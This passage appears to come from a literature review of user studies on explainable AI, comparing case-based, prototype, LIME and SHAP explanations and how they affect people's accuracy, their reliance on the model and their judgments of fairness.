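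The effect of the trace is the difference in accuracy between the groups with and without boxes for the same classifier. Both groups saw the same kind of decision and the same retrieved photographs, but only the group with boxes saw the correspondences. On ImageNet, the boxes raised accuracy by 1.15 points for EMD-Corr and lowered it by 0.33 for CHM-Corr, but neither change was significant. On birds, they raised it by 3.52 and 4.00 points respectively, and both gains were significant. A likely reason is that most people can recognise everyday objects without help but don't know which parts of a bird to compare.

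Comparisons between classifiers are harder to interpret, because each classifier made different mistakes and each group judged different photographs. People did best on ImageNet with ResNet-50, which gave no explanation, but its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The gain on birds also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. People who used CHM-Corr with boxes rejected 53% of its wrong labels, compared with 41% for ResNet-50 and 33% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. But they also rejected 14% of its correct labels, compared with 10% for ResNet-50 and about 4% for nearest neighbours. Rejecting more labels helps when half of them are wrong. If 85% of the labels were right, which is closer to these classifiers' real accuracy on birds, the same rates would give 81% correct decisions with CHM-Corr, 83% with ResNet-50 and 87% with nearest neighbours. Accepting every label would give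 85%. It's unclear how many of the extra rejections were due to the boxes, since the classifiers differ in other ways too.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the combination would be if the classifier handled the photographs it was confident about and people judged the rest. On ImageNet, adding people raised accuracy by 2.52 points for ResNet-50 and 2.53 for CHM-Corr, so explanations made almost no difference to the gain. On birds, the gains were 0.07 points for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for CHM-Corr.

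In a follow-up, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), people could tell CHM-Corr which parts of the photograph to use. Their decisions were no more accurate than with the fixed boxes. The researchers suggest that the birds were already large and central in most photographs, and that directing the classifier's attention helps little when the classifier is too weak to find the right answer.

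### LIME and two similar people

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared LIME explanations with explanations by similar cases, using decisions about people. Half of the 26 participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Most participants had experience with machine learning.

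Each participant first decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same cases again with a prediction from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For eight cases, they also saw a LIME explanation. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, along with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each. The model was right in 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5%.

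| | Income (% correct) | Biographies (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Prediction and LIME | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Prediction and two similar people | 71.1 | 71.2 |

When shown similar people, participants did better than they or the model did alone. The improvement over participants alone had a p-value of 0.07 for income and 0.04 for biographies. Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat these statistics as exploratory.

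The difference arose when the model was wrong. When it was right, participants made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with either explanation. When it was wrong, participants who saw LIME had been right in 31 of 78 cases on their own, but in only 16 with the model's help. When the explanation showed similar people instead, the number fell only from 38 to 34. One participant said that LIME's coloured highlights made them "think less".

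Participants who were shown similar people could also see whether the model had been right about them, which LIME's users couldn't. In 23 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar people, and participants made the correct decision in 20 of these. The model was never wrong about both when its main prediction was right. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from seeing the model's record on similar cases, which a developer could also display beside a LIME chart.

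The experiment had no condition with a prediction but no explanation, so it can't show whether LIME misled participants or whether they would have followed the wrong predictions anyway. It also didn't test a matching trace, because the random forest did not make its predictions by retrieving the two similar people.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), 46 people with technical backgrounds tried to predict the output of a neural network that sorted Boston housing into low, medium and high prices. Of these, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. The researchers replaced the names of the five features with codes such as F1, because people in a trial had relied on what they already knew about topics such as crime rates.

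Participants studied three explained examples and then predicted the network's output for two new ones, both of which the network had misclassified. They were correct in 20 of 48 attempts with LIME (42%) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34%), a difference that was not significant. Random guessing among the three classes would be correct 33% of the time. Participants with SHAP often named the true price class instead of the one the network predicted.

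The researchers then added explanations of cases that the network had misclassified and of similar cases with different outputs. Correct predictions rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP. But participants were answering the same questions about the same two test cases as before, so practice may have contributed. No group worked without explanations, so the results can be used to compare LIME with SHAP but not to tell whether either helps.

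In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared responses with and without explanations. They also tested a prototype model that labels each input according to the closest prototype in its latent space, so the prototype it displays is used in the decision. The 32 undergraduates in the study gave more than 2,100 responses about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000.

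Students took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the new output after the researchers changed the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one. The researchers balanced the cases so that students could not succeed just by knowing the correct label.

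The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The columns group the same responses by type of test and, separately, by type of data.

| | Forward | Counterfactual | Reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Prototype model | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |

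Only LIME's gain on income data and the prototype model's gain in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. With 20 such comparisons across five methods, about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone. The margins of error are also too wide to show that LIME is better than the prototype model, or the reverse.

In one case where the prototype explanation failed, the model matched a review of a "bittersweet" film with a review that praised a director's handling of a screenplay, but the explanation marked no words as important to the match. Students could see which prototype the model had chosen but not why, so they had little basis for predicting the effect of a change in wording.

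A similar experiment in *Proto-lm* (2023) tested a language model with built-in prototypes. People who saw the prototypes reproduced more of the model's outputs than people with a random baseline.

### When people find cases unfair

The experiments so far measured performance. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, instead asked whether decisions seemed just. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, among other things, and explained each decision in one of four ways:

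- Input influence listed how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person.
- Sensitivity stated what change would have altered the decision.
- Demographic explanations gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or other group.
- Case-based explanations described one similar person, such as an earlier insurance customer who had an accident the following year.

When 65 people compared all four explanation styles for the same person, they rated the case-based style lower on how appropriate the factors were and how fair the process was. For loans, they also rated the outcome as less deserved under that style. The case-based style differed most consistently from the sensitivity style. Most of these differences disappeared when 325 other people each saw only one style or no explanation, but style still had a significant effect on ratings of the factors and, for loans, of the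 process.

In interviews with 19 people, some objected that what happened to one person doesn't show what another will do. They liked sensitivity explanations that suggested a realistic way to get a better result.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested the same four styles on more than 160 online workers, using a model trained on real data about reoffending. The workers again judged the case-based style least fair. Some complained that the system had compared a defendant with too few people, or that only just over half of those people had reoffended.

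Neither experiment tested a matching trace, because neither showed people correspondences or the scores that determined a match. The explanations in the first experiment were fictional. Those in the second reported how many people had identical features, but the model had not made its decision by looking those people up.

### Dodge's case against explanation by cases

In *Position* (2022), Jonathan Dodge, who led the 2019 study, gave four reasons for his view that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the system classifies by nearest neighbours or something similar.

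First, people seem to dislike explanations that use examples. Besides the two fairness studies, Dodge cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples did not improve people's performance and persuaded them to follow advice even when it was wrong.

The second problem is that distance has no fixed meaning. A small difference may change the decision for an applicant near the boundary between approval and refusal, but not for one further away. Missing features make this worse, because people who look alike in the data may differ in something important that nobody recorded.

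Third, a few cases are weak evidence for a strong claim. They may describe the context of a decision without justifying the decision, and they can contradict it. In 16% of the test cases in the 2019 study, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the explanation was supposed to support.

The fourth is practical, because showing cases requires access to the training data and permission to reveal it. A detailed description may identify someone even if it omits their name.

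Dodge accepts that case-based explanations are sound for nearest-neighbour classifiers. The same exception covers EMD-Corr, CHM-Corr and the Structure-Mapping Engine, because they also use the cases they display. But the other objections don't depend on soundness. For example, a bank that matches a new applicant with an earlier borrower still has to protect that borrower's privacy. Unlike EMD-Corr, the Structure-Mapping Engine partly avoids the objection about distance because it names the relations that match.

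A case that contradicts the decision can also be useful, because it gives the reader a good reason to doubt the decision. In the experiment with incomes and biographies, participants overruled the model most successfully when they saw that it had been wrong about both similar people.

### Liking an explanation and performing better with it

People's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to its effects, so the fairness studies don't show that case-based explanations make people perform worse. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On income data, LIME got the highest average rating, 5.36, and the prototype model the lowest, 4.20. Yet the prototype model was the only method with a significant gain in counterfactual tests.

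Hase and Bansal also checked whether students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income data. These results are compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one, so ratings can't replace a test of how well people predict the model.

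In the housing experiment, Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two tasks had been harder. Fifteen said the first, but none of those fifteen had answered the questions in the second task correctly.

People's opinions still matter for some purposes. Someone refused a loan may reasonably care whether the process was fair, as well as whether they can predict the next decision. But Binns and colleagues warn that an explanation could exploit people's biases to make a decision seem more just. A bank therefore needs to know both how applicants judge an explanation and whether it helps them understand the decision.

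The experiment by van der Waa and colleagues challenges case-based explanations more seriously, because it measured performance. Together with the mixed results on dogs, it suggests that examples help only in some tasks and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive text with an AI's help. Some saw the two most similar texts, some saw words that LIME had highlighted, and some saw randomly highlighted words. All three groups did reliably better than people without explanations. The random highlights helped even though they did not reflect how the AI made its predictions. The same was true of the prominent-object heatmaps for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

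*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) examines whether people understand a model better when its attributions are more correct. According to the paper, earlier evidence on whether explanations help is mixed, and several studies found that explanations made people rely on an AI whether or not it was right.

In *CoAX*, Rawshan and Wang (2026) investigate why people struggle with attributions. Participants predicted an AI's decisions on tabular data with no explanation, with scores for each feature's overall importance, or with attributions for the particular case. The researchers then modeled the participants' reasoning strategies and compared these models with the participants' actual decisions. This could help designers tell whether an explanation failed because it lacked information or because readers used it in an unintended way.

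Recent work on prototypes gives some support to matching. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to predict the decisions of a program that drives a simulated racing car, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Performance and opinion again differed, since the group that saw prototypes was better at predicting failures than the group without explanations but did not report more confidence overall.

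*ProDG* (2026) describes a method that generates pictures of prototypes after the model has made its decision. People saw two explanations for a photograph, one based on the classes the network had responded to most strongly and one based on random classes, and chose the one they thought matched the photograph better. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet and less well on birds. The test used only three photographs from each collection, and success shows only that the pictures resemble the input, not how the network decided.

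Professionals have also begun to test prototype models. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) ran a three-stage experiment with a prototype-based model, in which ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from images. They measured trust, reliance and performance separately, and emphasised how much these varied between clinicians. A group average can hide that an explanation helps some people and harms others.

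### Readers and SME-style traces

None of these experiments tests whether people can use a trace like the Structure-Mapping Engine's, with named relations, correspondences and scores. Gates and Leake note in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* that researchers have done little to assess explanations even in case-based reasoning (CBR), the wider field of systems that solve problems by reusing stored cases.

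One of the closest studies, *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson), tested different ways of retrieving and presenting cases in such a system. It measured how good and how convincing people found the explanations, but that doesn't show whether they could follow a match or predict its result.

*HIVE* (2021) compared explanations from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM and other heatmaps on the same tasks. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these tasks hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although many of the networks don't work that way. People therefore didn't see the match as the network had used it.

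The experiment with hidden boxes suggests a better test for SME. One group could see only the stored case and the new one, while a second group could also see the correspondences and scores. Both groups would then predict what SME would do if someone deleted a fact, such as the CAUSE fact in the water and heat example.
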